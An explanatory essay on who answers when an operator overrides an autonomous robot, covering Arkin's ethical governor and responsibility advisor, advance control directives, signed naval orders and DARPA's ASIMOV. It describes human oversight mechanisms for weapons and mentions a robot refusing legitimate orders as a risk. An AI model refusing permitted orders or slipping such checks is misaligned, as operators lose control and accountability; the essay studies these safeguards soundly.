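# Who Is Accountable When an Operator Overrides an Autonomous Robot

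## The problem and the terms needed to discuss it

Accountability for autonomous robots concerns who has to answer when a machine that chooses its own actions hurts somebody. The question gets harder when the robot has rules about what it must not do and a person can override them. Engineers, lawyers and philosophers have written about it since the early 2000s, mostly about armed robots, though the question also applies to hospital delivery carts and driverless cars.

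In September 2006 the Associated Press reported that the US military had found a group of Taliban fighters at a funeral but declined to bomb them. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, turned the episode into a test scenario for software they were building at Georgia Tech for armed robots. Suppose such a robot is at the funeral. It recognises the fighters but refuses to fire because they are in a cemetery and one of its rules protects religious and cultural sites. The operator, watching from a console, orders it to fire anyway. It fires, and a mourner dies. Most people would first blame the operator, who went ahead despite a correct warning.

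Now suppose the robot was wrong to refuse. Its map is ten years out of date, the cemetery has moved, and the fighters are in an open field shelling a village. The operator orders the robot to fire, and a fragment kills a farmer nobody had seen. The order may well have been right. Attention then shifts to whoever supplied the map, and to whether the operator had reason to distrust it or was simply impatient. Had the operator deferred to the robot, the shelling would have continued, and the villagers would also have had reason to complain. *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008), a report for the US Office of Naval Research, lists a robot's refusal of an otherwise legitimate order among the risks of the technology.

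Or suppose nobody overrides the robot. It fails to recognise the cemetery and classifies the attack as permitted. The operator can see mourners on the screen and has twenty seconds to press a stop button, but does nothing. Whether that is as bad as giving the order depends on facts this example leaves out, such as whether twenty seconds was long enough to understand the picture and whether anyone had told the operator that stopping the robot was part of the job.

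### Robots, operators and overrides

"Robot" and "autonomy" have no standard definitions. Lin and colleagues define a robot as a powered machine that senses, thinks and acts. A toy car tethered to a remote control is not a robot under this definition, because it depends entirely on the person holding the control. A Predator drone with a distant pilot counts as a robot to the extent that it makes some decisions, such as navigation, by itself. They define autonomy as the capacity to operate in the real world without external control, once activated, for extended periods and in at least some areas of operation. They set aside the philosopher's sense, which involves free will and personhood, so calling a robot autonomous in the engineer's sense does not imply that it could deserve blame.

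Arkin and colleagues call a robot autonomous if it needs no direct human involvement beyond a high-level mission and makes its own decisions within that mission, including decisions to use lethal force. Outside the military setting, this means a robot that, once it has a task, chooses and carries out actions without a human approving each one.

A machine can be autonomous in one respect and not in another. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, split a weapon into four functions: trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility. Some precision-guided munitions move and trigger themselves but do not pick their targets. Samsung's sentry gun finds targets with motion detectors, but its other three functions are not autonomous. So it matters which function the harm came from. If the sentry gun picks out a farmer and a guard then fires, both the machine's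 selection and the guard's shot led to the farmer's death.

The operator is the person who supervises the robot while it acts and can intervene. Military usage is looser. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2023 edition of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the main US policy on autonomous weapons, defines an operator only as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system". That definition seems to include someone who launches a weapon and then has no further contact with it, and so cannot override it.

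An override is a human command that reverses the robot's decision to act or not to act. A positive override makes the robot take an action it has judged forbidden or not required. A negative override stops it from taking an action it has judged permitted or required. The operator who ordered the shot at the cemetery gave a positive override, and the one who watched for twenty seconds could have given a negative override but did not. In Arkin and colleagues' design, the robot may use lethal force only when a rule obliges it to, even if no rule forbids it. An operator can therefore use a positive override on a robot that is holding fire only because no rule requires it to shoot.

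"Positive" and "negative" describe the direction of a command and don't imply that it is right or wrong. A positive override could save a life if it makes a rescue robot lift a casualty whom the robot has judged too risky to move. A negative override could lead to many deaths if it halts a ship's defences while a missile is approaching. Arkin and colleagues write that when a commander overrides the robot's prohibitions, the machine stops being an autonomous robot and becomes an extension of the soldier, and the operators "must accept all responsibility for their actions". This view fits the first cemetery story well but fits the one with the old map rather badly, because the operator there only corrected somebody else's mistake.

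### How closely the human is involved

Writers on the subject usually place the human in, on or out of "the loop", meaning the cycle in which a machine senses, decides and acts. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) sets out the military versions:

- With a human in the loop, the weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A "fire and forget" missile belongs here, because a person picks the target even though the missile does the rest.
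- With a human on the loop, the weapon proceeds by itself while an operator monitors it and can halt the attack.
- With the human out of the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets after activation with no further intervention.

Civilian parallels might include a surgical robot that waits for the surgeon to confirm each cut, a self-driving car with a safety driver who can take the wheel, and a driverless taxi carrying only a passenger, who just names a destination.

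The primer describes a human on the loop who can halt an attack, which is a negative override, but it doesn't mention a robot that declines to act until a person insists. Such a robot has a human on the loop for most of its mission and something close to a human at the trigger for one shot. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites a broader definition of the human on the loop as an operator who oversees the robot and can override it, which leaves room for commands to act as well as commands to stop.

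A person's place in the loop is also a poor measure of how much they decide. Firlej and Taeihagh quote a US delegation telling a United Nations meeting that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button to approve strikes" exercises little judgment, if any. Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish direct control, such as the power to override a machine's decision, from indirect control, which depends on how far people can trust the system to perform as its designers intended. US defence policy relies heavily on indirect control. Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which the Congressional Research Service says requires people to decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not to control it manually. For cars, Firlej and Taeihagh found that the US Department of Transportation no longer assumed a human driver was necessary, while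 some states still required one.

The definitions are unsettled. The directive counts weapons with a supervising operator as one type of autonomous weapon, because they would keep selecting and attacking targets if the operator did nothing, whereas the primer contrasts supervised weapons with autonomous ones. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, discusses the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. Internationally, governments have come somewhat closer to agreement. On 4 September 2026 a United Nations expert group adopted by consensus a report that characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and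 engage a target without intervention by a human operating it.

### Kinds of responsibility

"Who was responsible?" can be a question about causes, blame, law or money, and the answers may name different people.

Causal responsibility is how much a person's choices contributed to an outcome, regardless of whether the person deserves praise or blame. If a nurse leaves a chair in a corridor, and a delivery robot swerves around it and knocks a patient down, the nurse's choice contributed to the fall, though hardly anyone would blame the nurse.

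A person is morally responsible for an action if they deserve praise or blame for it. This normally requires that they knew, or should have known, what was at stake and could have acted differently. A supervisor who has watched a robot clip people at the same corner all week and leaves it running to save time deserves blame, even if by luck nobody falls.

Legal responsibility depends on the consequences the law attaches to a person's conduct or position. Where the law forbids reading messages at the wheel, a safety driver who does so breaks the law even if the car is driving itself well.

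Accountability means having to explain an action and bear the consequences if the explanation is inadequate. An officer who has to justify a strike to an inquiry is accountable for it, even if the inquiry accepts the explanation.

Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or suffer a penalty for harm. If the law makes a hospital liable for injuries caused by its equipment, and the equipment breaks a patient's wrist, the hospital owes the patient money even if none of its staff did anything wrong.

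In the cemetery case, too, these can fall on different parties. The operator who gave the order contributed to the mourner's death and is probably to blame for it. A commander who never saw the screen may still have to explain why that operator was on duty, and a government may pay the compensation, if there is any. Arkin and colleagues describe their subject as ethical responsibility, but they also want a trail leading back to the people behind a war crime, which is mainly a tool of accountability. The difference matters for any scheme that asks people to accept responsibility in advance, because a person can agree to explain a robot's actions or pay compensation for them, but signing a form doesn't make that person a cause of them.

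### The laws of war and rules of engagement

The most detailed designs for robots that refuse orders were made for armed robots, partly because soldiers already work under written rules that a programmer can try to encode. The laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, are the rules on conduct in armed conflict set by treaties and international custom, and they bind every side, whoever started the fighting. Attackers must distinguish fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects. They must also take precautions to limit civilian harm, and must not cause such harm if it is excessive relative to the military advantage they expect. Rules of engagement are a military authority's orders on when and how its own forces may use force. They change from mission to mission and can be stricter than the laws of war, but they cannot make lawful what those laws forbid.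 Some are classified, as Firlej and Taeihagh note, so outsiders cannot always check which rules a robot was supposed to follow.

Arkin and colleagues store each rule in the robot as a constraint, which is a machine-readable prohibition or obligation. The basic prohibitions come from the laws of war, and the obligations to use force come from the mission's rules of engagement. In the cemetery scenario, the robot is obligated to fire on the fighters but prohibited from firing on that spot, and the prohibition takes precedence. A military lawyer might want to know more before agreeing, since a protected site can lose its protection when fighters use it for military purposes. Two pieces of software apply the constraints. The ethical governor checks each proposed action against them, and the responsibility advisor shows people what they are answerable for and requires them to accept it.

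### Who might have to answer

Lin and colleagues worried that responsibility for unlawful harm could fall on anyone from the manufacturer to the field commander, or even on the machine itself. Arkin and colleagues rule out the machine and argue that responsibility lies with the people who designed, deployed and commanded the robot, because they controlled its beliefs. That still leaves many parties, each of whom controls something different.

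- The operator controls the last chance to change course, by ordering an action the robot has refused or stopping one it is about to take.
- The commander, or in civilian life the employer, decides whether to send the robot, where to send it and who supervises it.
- The author of the rules decides, in ordinary language, what the robot must do and must not do.
- The engineer who encodes the rules decides how that language becomes constraints, including what data will count as a cemetery.
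- The tester chooses the situations the robot has to face before release and can report that it is not ready.
- The manufacturer controls the sensors, the software and the screen on which an operator learns that the robot has refused.
- The state decides which robots its forces and its citizens may use, and under what law.

One person can fill several of these roles, and a large organisation can spread one role over hundreds of people. "The state" can also mean a handful of offices. The Congressional Research Service, for example, lists the senior US officials who must approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Arkin and colleagues insist on separating the author of the rules from the engineer, and there is a precedent for doing so. Badly written or badly explained rules of engagement have contributed to unnecessary deaths among human soldiers,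 even where no robot was involved. The supplier of the outdated map fits none of the seven descriptions well.

A robot may cause harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible, because many people contribute to what it does and its users cannot always predict its behaviour. This concern is known as the "responsibility gap". The philosophers Andreas Matthias and Robert Sparrow argued for it, Matthias about machines that learn and Sparrow about robots in war, while Arkin and colleagues believe that explicitly assigning responsibility beforehand can largely address it.

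## How a robot flags a forbidden action

The best-known mechanism for making a robot refuse an action is the ethical governor, which Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan built in 2009 with funding from the US Army Research Office. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), a survey of such systems, the field generally credits Arkin's group with the first working example of ethical reasoning in a machine.

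Arkin's governor is named after James Watt's, which kept a steam engine running within safe limits. It sits between the robot's controller, which proposes actions, and its actuators, which carry them out. When the controller proposes lethal force, the governor checks the proposal and either lets it through or replaces it with doing nothing. In the designers' notation, no proposed response ρ may reach the actuators if it belongs to P<sub>l-unethical</sub>, the set of unethical lethal responses. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, a later overview, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner also allow the governor to substitute an acceptable alternative.

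Because the governor is a separate module, engineers can add it to a robot whose controller contains no rules. The designers did roughly that in their tests, where the controller proposed attacking every enemy it recognised. In an interview with Weng (2017), *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, Arkin explained that the full design also places constraints inside the robot's individual behaviours, so that fewer bad proposals reach the governor.

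### Evidence and rules

The governor works in two stages, evidential reasoning and constraint application. In the first stage, software takes in sensor data, the controller's proposed action, the boundaries of the mission area and any intelligence from the military network. It converts these into short logical assertions, such as "target is within the kill zone" or "target is near a medical facility", and posts them to a shared store called the evidence blackboard. It recomputes the assertions each time the controller proposes an action.

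The second stage compares the assertions with the stored constraints. Each constraint is a small record, and the designers' published example is the rule that stops the attack on the funeral:

| Field | Entry for the cultural-landmark rule |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Active | Yes |
| Brief description | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | Bans attacks on cultural property, including buildings devoted to religion, art and science |
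| Classification | Blank in the example; elsewhere it names a principle, such as proportionality, and sets the order of checking |
| Logical form | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

The logical form determines the verdict, and the descriptions are for people to read. Nothing in the record guarantees that the two match, and in this example they differ slightly. The description bans attacks on cultural property, while the logical form bans attacks on any identified target near it. This makes the robot more cautious than the description requires, but an engineer still had to choose the word "near" and set a distance for it.

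The constraints are stored in two databases. Long-term memory holds the laws of war and any standing rules of engagement, which persist from one mission to the next. Changing this database requires special permission from two people. Short-term memory holds the current mission's rules, both prohibitions and obligations. The "active" field lets planners switch a rule on or off without deleting it.

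### The order of the tests

The algorithm runs only while the robot has authority to use lethal force, military necessity exists, and someone has accepted responsibility for the mission. It applies four tests in a fixed order.

1. The robot must have identified the target with enough certainty. If it hasn't, it holds fire.
2. Every active prohibition must come out false. A single true one blocks the attack, and the robot reports this and replans. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot reclassifies the person as a non-combatant and tells friendly forces to take a prisoner.
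3. At least one active obligation must come out true. Otherwise the robot holds fire and carries on with its mission.
4. The robot must find a way of attacking that keeps the expected civilian harm proportionate to the target's importance.

With F for prohibitions and O for obligations, the whole condition is:

fire only if λ ≥ τ, and F₁ … Fₙ are all false, and at least one of O₁ … Oₘ is true, and the attack is proportionate

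The robot's perception system labels each thing it detects with a class, such as "combatant", and assigns the label a certainty, λ. People set the minimum certainty for each class, the threshold τ, before the mission starts. If τ for combatants is 0.95 and the robot labels a man a combatant with a λ of 0.90, it does not treat him as a legal target, though it may try to raise its certainty, for example by moving to a better viewpoint. Even if the certainty figures are accurate, about one in twenty people who only just reach a threshold of 0.95 will be mislabeled. The people who set the threshold therefore decide in advance how much risk civilians will bear.

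Arkin and colleagues concede that a robot could be designed without the third test, obligation, but they reject that design because "Permissibility alone is inadequate." The laws of war rule out certain attacks and leave a very large number of others open, and a robot given only prohibitions would have to choose among those by itself. The obligation test requires someone to have stated in advance which targets the mission requires. If the orders cover tanks and the robot finds soldiers asleep in an open field, it leaves them alone, although no rule protects them. In a chapter for a collection from the United Nations disarmament office, UNODA (2017), Arkin describes the obligation as derived from a human commander. Each attack can therefore be traced to a person's instruction, which is why Arkin's group thinks the requirement helps in assigning responsibility.

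The robot fires when all four tests pass. The algorithm has no step for letting a frightened conscript run away, as a human soldier might.

### A convoy beside a hospital

The designers ran the governor in MissionLab, a simulator for autonomous robots, on a simulated drone armed with four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound guided bombs. The drone could attack enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside two kill zones. In the cemetery scenario, the assertions matched the cultural-landmark rule, and the governor suppressed the attack at the second test.

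The other published scenario is harder. The drone finds an enemy convoy inside a kill zone, with a hospital a short distance to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. No prohibition applies, since the convoy itself is a lawful target, but the obligation "Enemy convoys must be engaged" does. The decision then depends on proportionality.

For this test, a human assigns the target a level of military necessity from 1 to 5. The convoy gets a 2. A table in the software permits only low collateral damage for a level 2 target, but even high damage for a level 5 target. The software starts with the most effective weapon and tries every release position from which that weapon would destroy the target. It rejects positions that would break a prohibition, such as any that would damage the hospital, and looks among the rest for the one with the least "carnage",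 an estimate that combines casualties and structural damage. If the best position is too destructive, the software moves to a less effective weapon and searches again. If no weapon has an acceptable position, the robot holds fire.

In the simulation, the search found a position for the 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but not the taxi, whose occupants might die. The governor approved the attack because that much harm was within the limit for a level 2 target.

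Arkin's group say the proportionality step follows Michael Walzer's principle of double intention, which requires an attacker to try to reduce civilian deaths, not just tolerate them as a side effect. The published algorithm only partly does this, because it minimises harm for one weapon at a time and stops at the first weapon that passes. In the group's sample figures, the bomb endangers non-combatants within 2,000 feet and has a 90% chance of stopping a small convoy, while a Hellfire missile endangers them within 20 feet and has a 20% chance. The missile might have left the taxi untouched, but the software never compared that benefit with the lower chance of success, because the bomb had already passed. The group stress that all these numbers are hypothetical. In a real system, somebody would have to supply them, and the people in the taxi would depend on that person's choices at least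 as much as on the operator's.

These demonstrations showed that the rule-checking worked as intended when the simulator supplied the facts. They did not measure error rates, compare the system with human soldiers, or use a physical robot. Arkin told Weng that the group meant only to prove the concept and never to field the system.

### Telling targets apart

All four tests depend on the robot correctly identifying what it is looking at. The designers called accurate target discrimination "a major assumption" of their research, and Arkin and colleagues conceded in their later overview that it was "currently beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations". They still expected machines to overtake people eventually because of faster processing, a wider range of sensors and data from many viewpoints at once. Arkin has added that a robot can wait when it is unsure, since it doesn't need to protect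 itself.

*Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) questions how such a robot could classify people correctly in wars where fighters wear no uniforms. The governor offers little protection against such errors. If the perception system labels a farmer a combatant with a λ of 0.97, the remaining tests rely on that mistake and may all pass without warning the operator. Arkin told Weng that such systems should be limited to narrow tasks in high-intensity wars between states, such as clearing a building, and not used in counter-insurgency. This limit is sensible, but it would exclude the Taliban fighters in the group's own cemetery scenario.

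*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that critics who say autonomous weapons cannot distinguish targets misunderstand the legal principle and overlook how militaries develop and deploy these weapons. If so, a robot with imperfect recognition could still be lawful in some settings, but much of the burden would move to the commander who judges whether a given setting is one of them.

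The governor also judges each attack separately. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) criticises such designs for assessing only single actions or short plans, and proposes keeping a running total of a machine's departures from acceptable behaviour. Arkin's group had built something similar, called the ethical adaptor. After each attack, it compares the actual damage with the governor's estimate and, if the damage is sufficiently worse, raises a number called "guilt". This number can only go up during a mission unless an operator intervenes. As it rises, the robot loses the use of its weapons, starting with the most destructive, so it can refuse an attack that would have passed all four tests earlier in the mission. At the maximum, the robot may not fire at all until people have reviewed what happened.

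### A governor for patients and carers

The design can also be used in robots that are not weapons. Parkinson's disease can stiffen a patient's face until it shows little emotion, and carers may then misread the patient or lose sympathy. In *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, Shim and Arkin adapted the governor for a small robot that sits with the patient and carer and steps in when their conversation goes wrong.

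The evidence stage and the blackboard remain. The constraints become if-then rules with an extra field for how the robot should respond. Four prohibitions cover yelling, foul language, interrupting and prolonged silence, and two obligations require the patient to stay until the session ends and everyone to remain safe. To detect yelling, the robot measures the patient's average volume over the first few minutes. The rule fires if the patient's voice stays a set amount above that average for a set time. The robot might then turn its head to the patient and say, "Let's calm down now."

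This reverses the military arrangement in two ways. The rules apply to people's behaviour, mostly the patient's, rather than to actions the robot proposes, and a broken rule makes the robot act rather than hold still. A specialist in occupational therapy who reviewed the rules wanted safety to take priority over all the other rules and asked for wording that didn't blame patients. Shim's project page, *Intervening Ethical Governor*, describes a later study in which the team put the software on a humanoid robot, showed videos of its interventions to people aged 60 or older and interviewed them about whether its responses were appropriate.

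### What people learn from a refusal

When the military governor blocks an attack, it sends a suppression message to the component that releases the weapons. It also reports the failed constraints to the robot's planning software, so that the robot can look for another course of action, and notifies the operator of the possible violation. The descriptions and the "origin" field are there to explain the violation to the operator. At the cemetery, the operator could read that the attack would break the cultural proximity prohibition and that the prohibition comes from the laws of war.

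That is more than most machines provide, and it gives the operator something specific to agree or disagree with. But a constraint has no field for the source of the evidence. If the robot refuses because of a ten-year-old map, the record includes the landmark rule but not the map's age, which is what the operator most needs to know before reversing the decision.

Recent designs keep the separate checkpoint but differ in how easily people can trace a refusal. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) keeps explicit moral reasoning in one module, which sets the permissible types of action, while a guard checks each proposed action against them. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, rely on a language model for a simulated robot arm. The model reads a description of the task and the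 software computes a risk score:

R = 0.6 × p(unsafe) + 0.2 × (1 − max p) + 0.2 × Var(p)

Here p(unsafe) is the model's estimate that the task is unacceptable, and the other terms reflect its uncertainty and the spread of its probabilities. If R reaches a preset threshold, the arm moves to a safe position. The model classified about 73% of written descriptions correctly, but it accepted roughly a third of the unacceptable ones. An operator whose robot arm stops because a score of 0.58 exceeded the threshold of 0.50 has no written rule to compare with the scene, although the designers consider their system easier to interpret than a purely learned filter.

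## What the responsibility advisor asks before a mission

The responsibility advisor must get someone to accept responsibility for the mission before the ethical governor can start. Arkin and colleagues designed it for two cases. In the first, the robot does something unethical because an operator or commander has overridden it, as in the cemetery shooting. In the second, an unintended unethical act results from a representational deficiency, meaning a fault in the robot's constraints or in how the operator or the software applies them. For example, a rule that recognises cemeteries by their headstones would miss a burial ground that has none.

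An operator who is about to override the robot gets a warning, but a representational deficiency in its rules triggers no warning. The advisor can address that deficiency only before the mission, by making people examine the rules and take responsibility for them while they can still correct them.

The group offer the advisor as a reply to Sparrow, who argued that holding a commander responsible for a war crime by an autonomous weapon would be unjust. They concede that expecting the advisor to solve every such problem would be naive, since even international courts often struggle to establish who is responsible for war crimes by humans. To answer Matthias's worry about machines that learn, they allow learning to change the constraints only between missions, and the advisor must explain any changes to the operator before the next one.

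### Who accepts what

In this design, people accept responsibility at four points:

- Authorising a mission. The operator accepts responsibility for committing the robot to the battlefield under the rules that the advisor has displayed.
- Overriding the robot. Whoever reverses a refusal has to confirm that they understand which rules they are setting aside.
- Writing and encoding the constraints. The author of the rules of engagement answers for what they say, and a second person answers for translating them into a form the robot can use. A developer must also accept responsibility for the wording and ethical appropriateness of a constraint before a fielded robot can use it.
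- Verifying that military personnel are in charge. Arkin and colleagues say that civilians, even trained ones, have no legal authority to conduct lethal operations on the battlefield.

An engineer might set the distance in the cultural-landmark rule, and accept responsibility for the rule, years before anyone plans a mission near a cemetery. The operator who relies on the rule then accepts responsibility for the mission. The group don't say how to divide the blame between them if the distance turns out to be too short.

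### What the operator has to read

The advisor treats obligations differently from prohibitions because obligations authorise killing. The operator must inspect every obligation that applies to the mission. The accompanying text must explain why an attack would be militarily necessary, how the robot decides that someone is a target, and how it will keep its response proportionate. The operator can ask for more detail, and the full design also calls for expert ethicists' verdicts on similar past missions as a second or third opinion.

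Operators learn most of the prohibitions during training. Before a mission, the advisor only has to tell them what has changed since then, and they must accept in writing the consequences of those changes. This saves time, but it relies on operators remembering their training.

Arkin's group contrasts its scheme with earlier proposals for keeping armed unmanned vehicles accountable. In one, commanders mark out a "kill box" in which the vehicle may attack after it has identified a target and obtained authority to fire. In another, people locate the targets before the vehicle arrives and then clear it to fire. In a third, a human overseer watches the vehicle and can countermand it. The group's robot also has kill zones, but people confirm them as constraints before the mission. People also name the classes of target in advance, and the robot must confirm each target on the spot before its constraints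 permit it to fire.

The operator accepts rules without knowing exactly what the robot will attack under them. An operator who ticks "Enemy convoys must be engaged" doesn't yet know that the convoy will be next to a hospital, or that a taxi will be on the other side.

### The five-step prototype

The group built part of this design into MissionLab, the simulator they also used for the governor. In the prototype, people must complete five steps before they can start a mission.

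1. The user enters a name, a military ID number and the date of their latest training. The advisor sends these to a server for checking. The server stood in for the Global Information Grid, the US military's information network.
2. The user chooses a mission from a library. They can compare missions, read a mission's history and rehearse it in simulation.
3. The advisor shows the mission's obligations one at a time, in plain text. The user clicks a box to confirm familiarity with each one and then sees related cases from the news, with a summary, the applicable laws of war and a rating of how relevant the case is.
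4. The advisor does the same for any prohibitions that are new or different since the user's training.
5. The user types their name to accept responsibility for the conduct of the mission. The advisor then passes the obligations and prohibitions to the ethical governor, and the mission can begin.

The prototype assumes that a commander has already approved every mission in the library, so the five steps record only the operator's acceptance. They don't test whether the operator understands the rules, and they wouldn't reveal that the robot's map was ten years old. A click shows that someone using that login moved past the screen, which might stop them from claiming later that nobody had told them about the rule. It doesn't settle whether typing a name makes a person morally responsible.

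### The feasibility experiment

Arkin and colleagues ran one experiment to test whether the prototype told users about all of a mission's obligations and prohibitions. In two scenarios, an experimenter played a naive user who tried to log on and carry out a mission.

The first was the Taliban muster in the cemetery. The advisor correctly told the user that the mission obliged them to fire on the targets but prohibited firing on targets near cultural property.

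The second came from a video known as "Apache Rules the Night". In it, insurgents are planting a roadside bomb when an Apache helicopter fires on three of them, killing two and wounding one. Someone instructs the pilot to kill the wounded man, and the helicopter then destroys a truck. The group saw several possible violations of the laws of war, including violations of the rules on prisoners and on searching for casualties. When the user prepared a similar mission for an unmanned aircraft, the advisor displayed the relevant obligations.

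The right warnings therefore appeared in both scenarios. The group wrote that the advice in the helicopter scenario was meant to prevent such an event from happening again, but the experiment can't show that it would. The only user was an experimenter playing a part, and nobody had to decide whether to shoot a wounded man. It is also unclear whether ignorance of the law was the problem in the original incident, since the pilot was following an instruction. A warning screen might have helped the pilot object, or the pilot might have clicked through it that morning and forgotten it.

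The group said that further experiments were under way to test whether people who used the advisor would follow the laws of war and rules of engagement more closely than people who did not. That is the right comparison, but the project's final report, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), does not include the results. Arkin wrote that the project had met all its goals and that the group had prototyped and demonstrated the advisor, but he gave no figures on users' decisions. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a later paper by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues on testing autonomous weapons, gives none either.

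### Advance control directives

The advisor was designed for robots whose operators can still step in after launch, which isn't always possible. A defence against cyberattacks may act faster than a person can think, an underwater vehicle may be out of contact for weeks with almost nothing happening, and a swarm may do too many things at once for anyone to follow. Devitt (2023) proposes in *Meaningful Human Command* that commanders take responsibility for such systems beforehand by signing an "advance control directive".

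The model is the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they would refuse if they became unable to decide for themselves. People began using these directives in the 1970s, mainly to avoid unwanted treatment near the end of life, such as tube feeding. They show that a decision can direct what other people do later, even when lives depend on it.

Care directives are also a discouraging precedent. Devitt reports extensive evidence that they do not lead to the outcomes that matter, because illness takes unexpected turns and patients rarely discuss the possibilities in enough depth. Devitt replies that a machine is easier to plan for than a patient, since people can restrict it to a few functions and it won't change its mind about the agreement. That removes one problem, but the battlefield can still change as unexpectedly as an illness.

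The analogy is also weak because a patient decides about their own body, while a commander decides mostly about other people's. The people near the target have not consented to anything. Devitt accepts that commanders may take the process less seriously because they are not in physical danger, but points out that they still risk legal responsibility and moral injury, the lasting distress of having taken part in something wrong.

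Preparing a directive takes much more work than completing the advisor's five steps. The commander works with lawyers, engineers, simulation experts and people with operational experience to run the system through many simulated situations. They slow down fast systems and speed up slow ones until a person can follow each decision. They also have to plan for inaction. Devitt asks whether an autonomous vessel that comes across a stranded boat should help, even if helping would reveal its position.

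The directive then describes the machine, the conditions it can work in and the missions it may carry out, along with the commander's goals and attitude to risk. It also sets out "responsibility lines", which separate the functions the manufacturer designed from the behaviour the commander authorised. Subordinates near the machine may also have duties, such as watching it and intervening where appropriate. Finally, the directive specifies what records the machine must keep for later review.

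The commander who signs must know the system intimately. Devitt suggests, more tentatively, that higher commanders should understand every directive under their command and accept ultimate responsibility for using the system. This would not depart far from military law and custom. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) quote Australian doctrine that a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability by virtue of being in command. They argue that as robots become more autonomous, it makes more sense to ask whether people command them meaningfully than whether people control every action.

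Devitt differs most from Arkin's group on when a signature makes someone responsible. In medicine, a directive carries little weight if the patient received misleading or incomplete information. Devitt argues that commanders who have seen only part of the relevant facts are likewise not acting autonomously enough to be morally responsible for what follows. An operator who accepted a mission without knowing about the old map would therefore have a partial defence, even with a typed name on file. Devitt also warns against turning serious decisions into a "box ticking ritual".

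The proposal is only an outline. Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, leaves the legal form to lawyers and the exact contents to each state, and does not endorse any particular use of autonomous weapons. The less controversial examples include robots that search collapsed tunnels for miners. It is still an open question whether anyone could write a good enough directive for a weapon that chooses human targets.

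### Signed orders at sea

A project at the Naval Postgraduate School, the US Navy's graduate university, focused on the orders themselves. Brutzman, Blais and Wu (*Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, 2020) worked with the weapons manufacturer Raytheon, which funded the research. The researchers wanted commanders to be confident that a distant robot would follow their orders and do nothing they had forbidden.

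The method has three steps. Planners first write the mission orders in a structured vocabulary that people can understand and machines can read. Software then checks the orders for gaps and contradictions, and finally the planners run them in simulation. Each phase of the mission ends in success, failure or an "exception", such as a breach of an ethical constraint. The orders specify what the robot must do next in each case, so a planner can trace every path through the mission before launch.

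Brutzman and colleagues wrote four scenarios of increasing difficulty. In the first three, the robot recovers a sailor who has fallen overboard, tracks a lifeboat and confronts pirates. In the hardest, an enemy makes a hospital ship appear to give off a warship's electronic signals. A robot swarm that reacted immediately would attack the ship, which would be a war crime. The project's orders require the robots to check the identification, and a human to confirm it and authorise any lethal force.

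The scenarios also yield a four-level scale for qualifying the robots, much as sailors are qualified. At the lowest level, a robot may carry out rescues close to its commander. At the highest, it may use lethal force, with human authorisation, where an enemy is trying to deceive it. Arkin's advisor checks the operator's training, and this scale adds a check on whether the robot is ready for the job.

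Commanders would accept responsibility with a digital signature, which uses a secret key to show who issued an order and that nobody has altered it since. This is much harder to dispute than a typed name. The researchers also considered keeping every message in a blockchain, a shared record that is hard to change without detection. If an enemy captured a robot, used it to attack a neutral ship and blamed a rogue commander, the signed record could show that the commander never gave the order. It could also reveal that a message was missing, possibly the one granting or refusing permission to fire.

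A commander can sign an order without understanding it, and a check for contradictions can miss an order that doesn't fit the facts, such as one based on the wrong map. The method was also unfinished in 2020, when Brutzman and colleagues wrote that they still needed to demonstrate it on all the missions and left the blockchain for future work.

### Autonomous Readiness Levels

Arkin and Wagner have since turned to measuring how well a weapon can be expected to behave. They are working with the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin under ASIMOV, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA. DARPA (2024) announced contracts with seven organisations to develop numerical tests of how ethically difficult a military task is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to perform it. According to The New Republic, the agency's 2024 budget request included $5 million for the programme, with $22 million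 to follow in 2025. ASIMOV does not build weapons. When the contracts were announced, its manager, T. J. Klausutis, said nobody knew whether the goal was possible.

According to its programme page, DARPA's *ASIMOV* is meant to give the people who test military systems a common language. Its tests measure performance against "military operational values", the principles that guide military personnel during operations, with particular emphasis on whether the machine follows the commander's intent.

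Arkin and colleagues start the assessment from the claim that the weapon acts ethically. Nobody can prove this directly, so they divide it into claims about the US Defense Department's five principles for AI, which say that a system should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. They keep dividing these into smaller claims until each can be settled by a test.

The weapon then receives a score for each principle, made up of a number and sometimes a letter. Zero means that the proposed use is illegal. One means that it meets the minimum legal standard, as a military lawyer defines it, and higher numbers represent percentage improvements on that minimum. The letters stand for ethical abilities beyond what the law requires:

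- A means that the weapon tries to reduce civilian harm, following Walzer's principle of double intention.
- B means that it takes account of honour.
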